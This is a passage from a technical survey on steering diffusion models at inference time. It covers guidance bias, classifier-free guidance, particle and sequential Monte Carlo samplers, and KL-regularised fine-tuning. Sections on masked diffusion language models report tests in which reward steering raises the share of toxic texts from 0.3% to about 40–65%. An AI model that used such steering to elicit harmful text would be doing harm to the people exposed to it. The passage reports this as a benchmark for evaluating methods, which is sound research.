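shortcut: (c − x_t/2) / (2τ²)

At τ = 0.1 the first denominator contains 0.51 and the second 0.01, so the shortcut's gradient is 51 times too large. The shortcut uses the denoised estimate as if it were the finished output, which leaves out the remaining uncertainty about x_T. With a linear reward r = a·x_T, both gradients equal a/2 and the shortcut is exact. The uncertainty still raises h_t, but by the same factor at every x_t, so the gradient doesn't change.

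The error in the final samples is much smaller than 51-fold. For this example one can solve the whole steered process, using the standard noisy sampler in small steps. The shortcut produces outputs with mean c(1 − exp(−1/τ²)) and variance (τ²/2)(1 − exp(−2/τ²)), while the true posterior has mean c/(1 + τ²) and variance τ²/(1 + τ²). With c = 1:

| τ | Exact mean | Shortcut mean | Exact variance | Shortcut variance |
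|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |

At τ = 0.1, the variance is half what it should be. Later guidance largely overrides the effect of earlier guidance, and near the end of sampling, when the uncertainty about x_T has shrunk to about τ², the shortcut's guidance is only about twice as strong as it should be.

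Early pushes matter more when the outputs form separate clusters, because they determine which cluster a sample ends up in. In *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*, Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) ran DPS with exact scores on a two-dimensional base distribution with two clusters, one centred about 3.4 above a line and the other about 4.9 below it. A noisy measurement indicated that the point lay on the line. The true posterior splits about evenly between the clusters, but DPS put 99% of its samples in the nearer one. Within each cluster, the samples also sat too close to the line. One would expect both errors if DPS treated the measurement as less noisy than it is.

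Porteous and colleagues also derive an exact formula for the bias. Unlike the true h_t, the shortcut's version is not a martingale, so it drifts up or down on average. The formula accumulates this drift along the path to each output and gives a weight that would correct the samples exactly, but computing the weight requires an average over many paths. A method called STSL requires less computation. It adds a push towards states where the finished output is less uncertain, which reduces the bias by making the drift more even across trajectories.

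With a learned reward, a further problem is that the denoised estimate may be something the model would never produce. Delgadino considers a base model whose only outputs are −1 and 1. Its denoised estimate lies between them, and equals 0 when the noisy state is 0. Under the reward r = x_T², both outputs score 1, so the exact guidance is zero everywhere. The shortcut gives the in-between estimates lower scores, so it wrongly pushes the state away from 0. For images, the analogue is a reward network scoring a blurry average of many pictures.

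### Oscillation near a hard constraint

The published DPS algorithm also has a numerical problem. It divides each guidance step by the current mismatch with the measurement, so the step does not shrink as the sample approaches a match. The same problem arises when minimising |x| by always moving a fixed distance towards zero: the point soon overshoots, then jumps back and forth forever. Porteous and colleagues saw this pattern when steering a model of handwritten digits towards the digit 3, where successive steps deviated in opposite directions. Smaller time steps do not help, because the algorithm does not scale the guidance step with the length of the time step.

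Practitioners often turn guidance off for the last few steps. This stops the oscillation but adds a second bias, since the base model then finishes the sample without using the measurement. Another remedy is an implicit step, which uses the gradient at the end of the step instead of the start. According to Delgadino, Google's image model Nano Banana uses the first remedy and a feature on Google's Pixel phones uses the second.

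### Classifier-free guidance

Most text-to-image models use no separate classifier. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced, one network learns both the conditional and the unconditional score because the training procedure randomly replaces the label or prompt with a blank. The sampler then combines the two scores with a guidance scale w:

w ∇log p(x_t | c) + (1 − w) ∇log p(x_t)

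Here c is the label or prompt, and w = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is the gradient of log p(c | x_t), so the network contains an implicit classifier. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* adds that the implied class probabilities are proper only if the two learned distributions are consistent under Bayes' rule.

Raising w above 1 greatly improves images. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that for DiT-XL/2, an older image model, the Fréchet inception distance fell from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at w = 1.5. This distance measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones. If the network's scores were exact, w = 1 would already match the real images of each class, so part of the benefit must come from compensating for the network's errors. However, *Analytic Distribution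 of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) notes that higher values of w often reduce diversity and oversaturate colours.

At the end of the trajectory, the combined score is the score of the distribution p0(x_T) p(c | x_T)^w, which is the target p* for the reward log p(c | x_T) at temperature β = 1/w. At earlier steps, it generally differs from the exact score for p*, because the exact twist function averages p(c | x_T)^w over the possible finished outputs, whereas guidance averages p(c | x_T) first and then raises the result to the power w.

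Two noisy states, A and B, can have the same average fit to the prompt but different exact twists. In this example, half the images finished from A fit perfectly and the other half do not fit at all, while every image finished from B fits with probability 0.5. With w = 5, the exact twist is 0.5 for A and 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, for B, so the target gives A 16 times the weight of B. Classifier-free guidance assigns 0.03 to both. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) draws the same distinction between reweighting each noise level and reweighting the finished outputs. In its two-dimensional example, guidance at w = 5 produced clusters that were too narrow and moved some samples into regions where the original data are rare.

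Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved the mismatch with a case they could solve completely. The unconditional distribution is N(0, 2) and the conditional one is N(0, 1). Their formulas give these variances for the finished samples:

| Guidance scale w | Reweighted distribution | DDPM (noisy sampler) | DDIM (deterministic sampler) |
|---|---|---|---|
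| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Without extra guidance, the two samplers agree. As the guidance scale w grows, the output distributions of both become too narrow, and the deterministic sampler's narrows exponentially fast. Because the effect of w depends on the sampler, a given guidance scale doesn't correspond to a fixed temperature.

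In the second example, the unconditional distribution has two well-separated clusters and the condition picks one of them. Any finished output clearly belongs to one cluster, so p(c | x_T) is nearly 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes almost nothing. The reweighted distribution is therefore the chosen cluster for every w above 1. Guidance still shifts the samples away from the cluster's centre, because the clusters overlap at high noise and the implicit classifier gives intermediate probabilities there. The deterministic sampler also makes the cluster lopsided.

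Bradley and Nakkiran then show that, in the limit of small steps, the noisy sampler with scale w alternates between a deterministic denoising step for the ordinary conditional model and a step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics follows a score and adds noise, and if it ran for long enough at a fixed noise level, it would sample the distribution with that score. Here, that distribution is the reweighted one for the current noise level, but with power 2w − 1 instead of w. Guidance takes only one Langevin step before the noise level changes, so it doesn't converge to this distribution. Running more Langevin steps at each level, with the intended power, should bring the samples closer to the reweighted distribution.

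Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve a case with several clusters under one condition. They model the unconditional distribution as a single broad Gaussian, on the grounds that unconditional models produce much cruder images than conditional ones. For the deterministic sampler, guidance multiplies each cluster's offset from the overall centre by w, which exaggerates the cluster's distinctive features. It also concentrates the samples around one point, the guided sampler's output when the starting noise is zero. This concentration has a limit, so the samples do not all collapse to that point.

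Their one-dimensional example has conditional clusters at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and an unconditional distribution N(0, 1). At w = 3, the reweighted distribution has clusters at about −9 and 9, still with variance 1. Their formula instead gives a skewed cluster on the positive side, with a median of about 8.1 and a middle half about a third wider than that of the reweighted cluster. In this case guidance exaggerates the cluster's position by roughly the right amount but gives it the wrong shape. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large pretrained image models, though the concentration was limited.

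Most remedies aim to improve the images, not to reach the reweighted distribution. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) describes schedules that keep guidance weak early on, when the state is noisiest, and others that apply it only within a chosen range of noise levels. Its own method generates an image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds some noise to the image and denoises it with guidance.

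### Calibrated guidance

These errors matter in scientific uses, where the spread of the samples is supposed to show how uncertain the answer is, but they may not matter to someone who wants one attractive picture. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues, 2026) traces the errors to four approximations that extra computation cannot correct.

- **Scoring the denoised estimate.** This fails for essentially any likelihood that has a peak among the possible outputs, because averaging flattens the peak. In the Gaussian example at τ = 0.1, the exact h_t never exceeds 0.14 of the likelihood's maximum, but the shortcut's version reaches the maximum itself.
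- **Treating the possible outputs as Gaussian.** Some methods average the reward over a Gaussian around the denoised estimate. That would fix the Gaussian example completely, but it fails when the data have two clusters.
- **Optimising each step.** Control-based variants search for the best small nudge at every step, but they usually still judge it by the reward of the denoised estimate.
- **Rescaling the gradient.** Multiplying the gradient by a guidance scale is wrong even if the gradient itself is exact, for the reason that affects classifier-free guidance.

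Their replacement estimates the average directly. At each step, the sampler draws K finished outputs from the base model's possible continuations of x_t and scores them all. The gradient-based version differentiates the average of exp(r/β) with respect to x_t. The gradient-free version gives each draw x⁽ⁱ⁾ the weight w_i = exp(r(x⁽ⁱ⁾)/β) and computes a steered denoised estimate,

Σ w_i x⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σ w_i

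which the sampler uses in place of the usual one. This version needs no gradient of the reward, so it also works with a simulator. Both versions become exact as K grows, and the temperature enters inside the average, where it belongs.

Drawing finished outputs at every step takes a lot of computation. With N denoising steps and K draws per step, full inner runs need KN(N − 1)/2 network evaluations, or about 2.5 million for N = 100 and K = 512. Geyfman and colleagues reduce this number with a network that denoises in one step. For each draw, they denoise x_t, add fresh noise to return to the same noise level, and denoise again. They have no proof that this gives the right distribution of outputs, but in their imaging test it matched full inner runs in a small fraction of the time.

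The calibration test used five standard inference problems with known reference samples. The score is the accuracy of a classifier trained to distinguish a method's samples from the reference samples, so 0.5 is ideal and 1 means the classifier can always tell them apart.

| Method | Average over five problems |
|---|---|
| Calibrated guidance, gradient-free | 0.527 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (No-U-Turn Sampler) | 0.553 |
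| Calibrated guidance, gradient-based | 0.681 |
| Loss-guided diffusion (Gaussian approximation) | 0.750 |
| DPS | 0.803 |

These problems have priors with simple formulas, so every method could use exact denoised estimates, and network error cannot explain the gap. DPS scored 0.998 on one problem, so its samples barely resembled the posterior. The gradient-free version outperformed the gradient-based one because a few high-likelihood draws with large gradients can dominate the latter. A conventional Markov chain came close to the best result, so small problems like these don't require a diffusion sampler.

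The second test was to reconstruct black-hole images from radio-telescope measurements using a learned diffusion prior. The metric was peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher values mean a closer match to the true image.

| Method | Ratio | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DPS | 25.86 | 24 seconds |
| PnP-DM, the best earlier method | 26.07 | 45 seconds |
| Calibrated, K = 128 | 25.36 | 48 seconds |
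| Calibrated, K = 512 | 26.10 | 2.9 minutes |
| Calibrated, K = 4,096 | 26.39 | 22.9 minutes |
| Calibrated, K = 65,536 | 27.08 | about 6 hours |

Calibrated guidance scored slightly higher than PnP-DM at 2.9 minutes per image and one decibel higher at about six hours, but 0.7 decibels lower when the two methods had roughly equal time. This test is also a weak measure of calibration, because it compares each reconstruction with a single true image. The steady improvement with K is still informative, because more computation does not remove the shortcut's bias.

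The method works poorly when the likelihood is very narrow. In the Gaussian example with x_t = 0, c = 1 and τ = 0.1, about 4% of the draws land within 0.1 of c. With ten independent coordinates, about one draw in 60 trillion would land that close in all of them. Geyfman and colleagues acknowledge that the draws will almost surely miss a likelihood confined to an infinitely thin surface, and that methods whose guidance is too strong can then score better on the task.

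### When the states are discrete

Diffusion models for text, DNA and proteins move between sequences of tokens by jumps, such as filling in a blank. There is no direction in which to push, so the exact rule changes the rates of the jumps instead. If the base model jumps from sequence x to sequence y at rate Q(x → y), the steered rate is

Q*(x → y) = Q(x → y) · h_t(y)/h_t(x) = Q(x → y) · exp((V_t(y) − V_t(x))/β)

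To apply this rule, the sampler only has to compare single-token changes, because the chance that two tokens change at once in a very short time step is negligible, as Uehara and colleagues explain in their tutorial. A protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, but at most 100 × 20 = 2,000 single-token changes. A text with 1,000 blanks and a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50 million, which is too many to evaluate at every step.

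A cheaper approximation, from Nisonoff and colleagues, brings the gradient back. A network represents each token as a list of zeros with a single one, and mathematically it accepts values in between. One can therefore differentiate the value network at the current sequence and use the slope to estimate the effect of every possible change at once. With β = 1, this replaces the exact factor with

1 + ∇V_t(x) · (y − x)

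In a continuous model, the corresponding approximation becomes exact as the steps shrink, but a token swap has a fixed size, so Uehara and colleagues warn that the method has no formal guarantee here. Suppose the value network's output is the square of an input that a swap changes from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is zero, so the approximation leaves the rate unchanged, while the exact rule multiplies it by e. The approximate factor can also be negative, which is meaningless for a rate. Using exp(∇V_t(x) · (y − x)) keeps it positive but still relies on the same slope.

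Scoring a denoised estimate is also awkward for discrete data. The average of several possible programs is a table of token probabilities, so a reward that depends on whether a program runs cannot be applied to it. In molecular design, even when the states are continuous, many rewards come from docking simulations or chemical descriptors that have no usable gradient. A sampler can instead draw a few candidate next states from the base model and choose among them by value, which requires neither a gradient nor a score for every possible change.

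## Particle methods for diffusion models, including diffusion language models

Sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising partial samples and drops the others, also works for diffusion models. The algorithm denoises N samples in parallel, scores them at intermediate noise levels and resamples them. A diffusion model predicts a finished output at every step, so an ordinary reward model can score that prediction, whereas a half-written text has no ending to score. Copies of a noisy image can also still become different images, unlike copies of a partial text, which share its tokens permanently. The sampler must add different noise to each copy for this to happen, because a deterministic sampler would make all the copies end up identical.

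Resampling uses only the reward's value, so it doesn't need a gradient. When a gradient is available, guidance can serve as the proposal, and the weights then correct its errors.

### The Twisted Diffusion Sampler

*Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe and colleagues, 2023) combines gradient guidance with twisted SMC. Its approximate twist ĥ_t is the likelihood of the desired observation, evaluated at the denoised estimate. At every step, the algorithm moves each particle using a proposal guided by the gradient of log ĥ_t, assigns it the usual twisted-SMC weight, and resamples. With one particle, this reduces to ordinary gradient guidance. As the number of particles grows, they converge to the posterior even if the denoised estimate makes ĥ_t a poor approximation, because the final ĥ equals the true likelihood. In two-dimensional tests with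 known answers, the squared error of the estimated mean fell in inverse proportion to the number of particles, while gradient guidance alone did not improve with more samples.

The guarantee is of little use when the number of particles, N, is small. In the two-cluster example of Porteous and colleagues, gradient guidance put 99% of its samples in one of two clusters that should each have received about half. With that proposal, 16 particles would include none from the other cluster 85% of the time, and the weights cannot correct for a cluster that no particle reaches. A 95% chance of including at least one particle from the other cluster would require about 300 particles.

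On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, sampling with 64 particles produced the requested digit almost every time, as measured by the same classifier that supplied the likelihood. Importance sampling with the same guided proposal and number of particles, but no resampling, did about as well, so the improvement on MNIST came from the weights.

The main test was a protein design task called motif scaffolding. A motif is a small group of atoms that gives a protein its function, and the model must design the rest of the protein to hold it in place. Wu and colleagues used eight particles to steer FrameDiff, which was not trained for this task, and compared it with RFdiffusion, which was. In a computational check of the designs, each method had the higher success rate on 11 of 24 problems, and both failed on the other two. The steered model won 9 to 3 on proteins shorter than 100 amino acids and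 lost 8 to 2 on longer ones. The likelihood used for steering averaged over up to 1,000 positions and 100 rotations of the motif, which adds little computation because every combination uses the same denoised estimate.

### Feynman–Kac steering

*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz et al., 2025) removes the need for a gradient. Particles usually follow the base model, and the algorithm weights them with "potentials", positive functions whose product along a trajectory must equal exp(r(x_T)/β). With any potentials that satisfy this condition, the sampling distribution approaches the target p* as N grows, but some potentials need far more particles than others.

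Let r̂_t be the reward of the denoised estimate. The difference potential, exp((r̂_t − r̂_{t−1})/β), favours particles whose scores are rising. The max potential, exp(max r̂/β), uses the highest score so far. Suppose β = 0.1 and two particles start with equal scores, then score 1.0 and 0.9 at each of four checks. The difference potential favours the first particle only once, by a factor of 2.7. The max potential does so at every check, for a total factor of 55. A final potential divides out the excess weight, but it can't bring back a particle that the algorithm has already dropped. In the experiments, samples produced with the max potential matched prompts better, but there could be less variety among the particles.

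The main image test used ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences, with β = 0.1 and resampling every 20 steps out of 100. GenEval is a separate benchmark that measures how well images match their prompts.

| Model and method | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters), one sample | 0.510 | 0.37 |
| Same model, best-of-4 | 0.617 | 0.89 |
| Same model, Feynman–Kac steering with four particles | 0.629 | 1.01 |
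| SDXL (2.6 billion parameters), one sample | 0.557 | 0.87 |
| SDXL fine-tuned on preferences, one sample | 0.581 | 0.86 |

Steering lets the small model outperform a model more than three times its size, but most of the improvement comes from choosing among four images. Resampling accounts for only 0.012 of the 0.119 gain on GenEval. The scores are also for the highest-reward particle, not one drawn in proportion to its weight, so they measure how well the method finds high-reward images more than how well it samples from p*.

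Gradients still help when they are available. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a single gradient-guided sample reached an ImageReward of 0.67 in 20 seconds, and four unguided particles reached 0.90 in 8 seconds. Four particles with guided proposals reached 1.29, but took 55 seconds.

### Selecting among next steps

Li and colleagues proposed soft value-based decoding (SVDD) in 2024. At each step, it draws several candidates for a sample's next state from the base model, estimates the value of each and continues from one of them. As Singhal and colleagues describe it, SVDD keeps the highest-scoring candidate, which corresponds to β approaching zero. Selecting a candidate with probability proportional to exp(V̂/β) would approximate the exact step rule. With many candidates, this would sample from p* if the values were exact, but adding candidates cannot correct errors in the values.

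Selecting at every step moves sampling much further from the base model than selecting once. Choosing the best of four candidates once produces a divergence of 0.64 from the base model, if no scores tie, while doing so at each of 100 steps produces a divergence of 64 over whole trajectories. Best-of-N would need about 10^28 complete samples to reach the same divergence. Selecting at every step can therefore find high rewards quickly, but it depends heavily on estimates that may be wrong.

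### Feynman–Kac correctors

Feynman–Kac correctors, which Skreta and colleagues introduced in 2025, correct the mismatch between classifier-free guidance and the reweighted distribution it suggests by keeping the combined score and adding weights to the particles. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (Mattar and Freedman, 2026) explains the construction, which starts with a target distribution at each noise level. A particle's log-weight grows at rate g, the difference between the rate at which the guided steps change the particles' distribution and the rate at which the target distribution changes.

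For classifier-free guidance with the standard noisy sampler, the calculation gives, up to a constant shared by all particles,

g = ½ σ(t)² w(w − 1) |s_c − s_u|²

where w is the guidance scale and s_c and s_u are the conditional and unconditional scores. At w = 1, the weights never change. At higher w, particles gain weight where the two scores disagree. In the Gaussian example of Bradley and Nakkiran, the disagreement grows with distance from the centre, so the weights widen a distribution that guidance had made too narrow. At w = 2, they raise its variance from 0.58 to the intended 0.67. The sampler has already computed both scores, so the correction needs no extra network evaluations.

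Similar formulas exist for sharpening one model's distribution and for multiplying the distributions of two models. Mattar and Freedman extend them to other combinations, such as mixtures and ratios, with an optional reward. Their samples closely matched exact answers for Gaussian models, and they also steered models of MNIST digits.

| Method | Proposal | What it weights | When it resamples | What exactness requires |
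|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted Diffusion Sampler | Guided step | Change in ĥ, corrected for the guidance | Every step | Many particles |
| Feynman–Kac steering | Usually the base model's step | Potentials that multiply to exp(r/β) | A few chosen steps | Many particles |
| SVDD | Several base-model steps from one state | Estimated value of each candidate | Every step, within one sample | Many candidates, exact values and selection at the intended β |
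| Feynman–Kac correctors | Step along the combined score | Accumulated g | Periodically | Many particles, exact scores and small steps |

### Weak early scores and shared ancestors

Early in denoising, the state contains little information about the finished output. If outputs follow N(0, 1) and the state is an output plus noise of variance n, the denoised estimate explains a share 1/(1 + n) of the variation in outputs, which is half when n = 1 and 1% when n = 99. The particle weights can still differ a lot. At β = 0.1, if the reward model happens to score one blurry estimate 0.3 higher than another, the first gets 20 times the weight, so resampling on such scores discards particles mostly at random.

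Repeated copying also reduces the number of distinct ancestors. Suppose four particles always have equal weights and each resampling makes four independent draws. After four rounds, there is a 45% chance that all four descend from the same starting particle. Reaching a single common ancestor takes about six rounds on average, or roughly 2N rounds for larger N. Unequal weights make it happen sooner. A common ancestor near the start of sampling does limited harm because later noise separates the copies, but one near the end leaves N almost identical images. Resampling less often slows the loss of distinct ancestors. Systematic resampling also slows it, and in the equal-weight example it would copy each particle exactly once.

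*Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses more of its computation to choose the starting noise. Guidance weakens as the noise strength σ falls, so a particle that starts in a poor region may never leave it. The method therefore samples x_0 in proportion to p0(x_0) exp(r̂_0(x_0)/β) before running SMC.

This is difficult because the starting noise of FLUX, a large image model, consists of 65,536 numbers. A standard Markov chain that follows the gradient and then accepts or rejects each move needs steps that shrink with the cube root of the dimension, here by a factor of about 40. Yoon and colleagues use the update

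x' = [(1 − ε/4) x + (ε/2) ∇r̂_0(x)/β + √ε z] / (1 + ε/4)

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and ε is the step size. If the reward is constant, this update preserves the standard Gaussian exactly in any number of dimensions, because (1 − ε/4)² + ε = (1 + ε/4)². Rejections then come only from the reward.

The method achieved the highest rewards on three tasks: placing objects in given boxes, drawing a given number of objects and producing attractive images. It beat SMC started from random noise, from the best of many random noise samples and from noise chosen by standard Markov chains. It needs a differentiable reward and a model that can predict a clear image from pure noise, as some distilled models can. It cannot help a memoryless sampler, because the starting noise carries no information about the output.

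### Masked diffusion language models

In a masked diffusion language model, all particles start from the same blank text, so there is no starting noise to choose. Once the model fills a blank, the token usually stays, so all copies of that particle keep it. The denoised estimate is only a table of token probabilities, so the algorithm usually has to draw complete texts from it to score.

Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a model with 170 million parameters, towards text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability. They then measured the text's perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. Four particles reduced perplexity from 85.3 to 49.0, compared with 55.5 for best-of-4 and 46.9 for best-of-8. Resampling therefore lowered perplexity less than doubling the number of samples did. With a simpler reward based on three-word sequences, however, four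 particles reached 40.3, compared with 45.9 for best-of-8.

The benefit is clearer for rare properties. In a test meant to expose harmful behaviour, steering with eight particles raised the share of toxic texts from 0.3% to 64.7%. Without steering, eight independent samples would include a toxic one only about 2.4% of the time.

Nested SMC gives each particle several candidate next states, as SVDD does, but also corrects the particle's weight. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, draw M candidates from each of N parents and give each candidate the weight ĥ_{t+1}/ĥ_t. For each parent, the algorithm picks one candidate with probability proportional to its weight and uses the average of the M weights to resample between parents. They point out that the "nested SMC" in the tutorial by Uehara and colleagues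 omits the division by ĥ_t, so it does not converge to p* even with infinitely many particles.

A second version, fully adapted nested SMC, computes the averages before it chooses parents. If it chooses one parent several times, it can draw a different child each time instead of copying the same state.

| Method on MDLM, β = 0.1 | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 85.3 |
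| Best-of-N | 2.2% | 55.5 |
| Ordinary SMC | 25% | 49.0 |
| Nested SMC, N = 4, M = 8 | 39% | 42.3 |
| Fully adapted nested SMC, N = 4, M = 8 | 40% | 42.9 |

The comparison may favour the nested methods, which consider 32 candidates at each step. The three baseline perplexities are the same as those Singhal and colleagues reported for one sample, best-of-4 and four particles. In a separate test with N = 8, the fully adapted version helped most on long texts. It produced toxic text 47% of the time when the classifier scored 300 tokens, compared with 30% for nested SMC and 29% for ordinary SMC.

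Particle Gibbs refines whole trajectories over several rounds. Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, keep one complete trajectory as a reference. In each round, they run SMC with the reference as one of the N particles, which the others can copy but resampling can't remove, and then draw a new reference from the finished particles. They prove that this converges to p* as the number of rounds grows, even with two particles, provided that the intermediate values are exact. However, the published pseudocode applies the full factor exp(r/β) when choosing the new reference, although the product of the step weights already equals that factor, so as written it targets half the intended β.

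They tested it on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) with LLaDA-8B-Instruct and a reward model that scores partial solutions. Two rounds of eight particles solved 93.3% of problems, compared with 92.3% for one round of SMC with 16. An adaptive version starts from a greedy answer and continues only if that answer's reward is below a threshold. It solved 90.1% with an average of 2.9 particles, while SMC solved 88.6% with four. Other samplers could use the same stopping rule, so the fixed-budget comparison is better evidence of the refinement's benefit.

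When particle Gibbs runs for only one round, the reference trajectory takes up one of the particles. On a test of grammatical acceptability with MDLM and four particles, particle Gibbs scored 77% and Feynman–Kac steering scored 92%. With 64 particles, they scored 99% and 98%. Dang and colleagues also report that the effective sample size rose to 7.8 out of 8 over eight rounds. This shows that the final particles had similar rewards, which would also be true if they were near-copies of one another.

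### Learning the twist from earlier runs

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improves the proposal between runs. The algorithm runs SMC with its current twist, computes the remaining weight of each trajectory and trains the twist to make high-weight trajectories more likely. A few trajectories could dominate this training, so the algorithm first raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1. For example, a power of one half reduces a ratio of 1,000 between two weights to about 32. The algorithm chooses the power that keeps the distribution of reweighted trajectories within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler.

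On MDLM, the new method reached a perplexity of 29.8 with three runs of 16 particles, compared with 36.7 for Feynman–Kac steering with 48 particles. Its texts were less varied, with a distinct word-pair score of 0.77 instead of 0.83. Its grammar score was much higher (0.73 against 0.39), but the comparison is not fair because the new method steered on both grammar and perplexity, while the baseline steered on perplexity alone.

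On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang and colleagues used ImageReward for steering.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 0.945 | 0.670 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, eight particles | 0.930 | 0.630 |
| Trust-region twisting, two runs of four | 0.979 | 0.601 |

The learned twist raised the reward it was trained on, but best-of-8 matched the prompts better. Best-of-N also beat Feynman–Kac steering here, scoring 0.750 on ImageReward with four samples, compared with 0.718 for steering. Singhal and colleagues had found the opposite on this model, with 0.737 for best-of-N and 0.898 for steering. Both groups used 100 steps and the same guidance scale, so the benefit of resampling seems to depend on finer implementation details.

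### Guarantees for a learned model

The convergence theorem of Wu and colleagues takes the learned model as the prior, so errors in the network change the target itself. Strasman, Victorino Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling*, instead bound the distance from the true data distribution, reweighted by the reward. In outline, the bound is

error ≤ A/√N + B · (starting-noise error) + Σ [C√δ + D · (score error) + E · (potential error)]

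where δ is the numerical step size, the sum runs over the resampling times and the coefficients can differ between them. The starting-noise error arises because the sampler begins from an exact Gaussian, whereas the noising process only comes close to one. The potential error measures how far the weights in use depart from those the target requires. More particles reduce only the first term. The bound covers averages of any quantity that grows no faster than the square of the output, including means and variances.

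The theorem assumes that the learned score pulls distant states back towards the centre and grows at most linearly, and that the time steps are small enough. The potentials must be positive and bounded, although they may come arbitrarily close to zero. The data must have a smooth density that is positive everywhere, with finite fourth moments and finite Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the density varies. The theorem also places technical conditions on the particle weights. It does not cover masked language models, because their states are discrete.

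In a test on four Gaussian clusters, the error fell as N grew, then levelled off when the samplers used approximate steps. Errors introduced early had less effect on the final distribution because later steps damped them. The coefficients in the bound reflect this damping, which is probably weak when the clusters are far apart.

The bound averages the score error over the states that guidance favours. A network that is accurate on typical images may be much less accurate on the unusual ones that a strong reward selects, and adding particles cannot correct this error.

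## Training the model to reproduce the posterior

Value guidance and particle methods need extra computation for every output, whereas fine-tuning needs it once, to change the network's parameters so that its ordinary samples approximately follow p*. This is called amortised inference. If a four-particle sampler uses as much computation as four ordinary generations, a fine-tuned model saves three generations per output, so a training run equivalent to three million generations reduces total computation only after a million outputs. Training is therefore rarely worthwhile for a reward that a developer will use only a few times, since every new reward or temperature requires another run. The two approaches also combine well, because a fine-tuned model can be the proposal for a particle method.

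Let q be the distribution of the model being trained. Three families of objective reach their optimum at q = p* if the network can represent p*. They differ mainly in the samples they need.

### Policy gradients: samples from the current model

Minimising KL(q, p*) is the same as maximising the RLHF objective, whose gradient is

E_q[(r(x) − β log(q(x)/p0(x)) − c) ∇log q(x)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and c is any constant, called the baseline. At each training step, the current model writes several outputs, the developer scores them, and the update makes outputs with above-average scores more likely. The baseline reduces noise without changing the average gradient, because ∇log q averages to zero under q. The method needs only the reward's value, so the reward can be a program that checks an answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm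 in early RLHF, trains a value network to estimate the baseline. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

The formula also works for diffusion models, as long as the sampler adds noise. Each denoising step is then a draw from a Gaussian with a known density, and log q(x) is the sum of the steps' log densities. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues cite Black and colleagues, who apply PPO in this way.

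Popular implementations often follow a different gradient. They estimate the KL penalty token by token from sampled text, using the ratio ρ = p0(token)/q(token). One estimator is −log ρ. Another, ρ − 1 − log ρ, has the same average but is never negative and usually varies less. A developer can subtract either estimator from the reward, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared all four combinations of estimator and placement.

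| Estimator | Where it goes | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log ρ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| −log ρ | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| ρ − 1 − log ρ | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| ρ − 1 − log ρ | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Differentiating −log ρ directly has no effect on average, because it leaves out how changing the parameters changes which texts the model samples. GRPO usually uses the penalty in the last row. Its average gradient at each token is −E_q[ρ ∇log q], which equals −E_p0[∇log q]. This is the gradient of KL(p0, q) for the next token, rather than of the intended KL(q, p0).

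Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. The combination with the correct gradient performed better on mathematics and on college science questions outside the training data.

Another error arises when the samples come from an older copy of the model, as they do when separate machines handle generation and training. The gradient then needs importance weights, which GRPO's penalty omits. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives these weights for both directions of the KL.

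### Distributional policy gradients: reweighted samples

The gradient of KL(p*, q) is −E_p*[∇log q(x)]. Following it means training the model to predict samples of the target, just as pretraining teaches it to predict human text. Since samples from p* are not available, the distributional policy gradient draws from q and reweights. The update direction is

E_q[w(x) ∇log q(x)], with w(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / (Z q(x))

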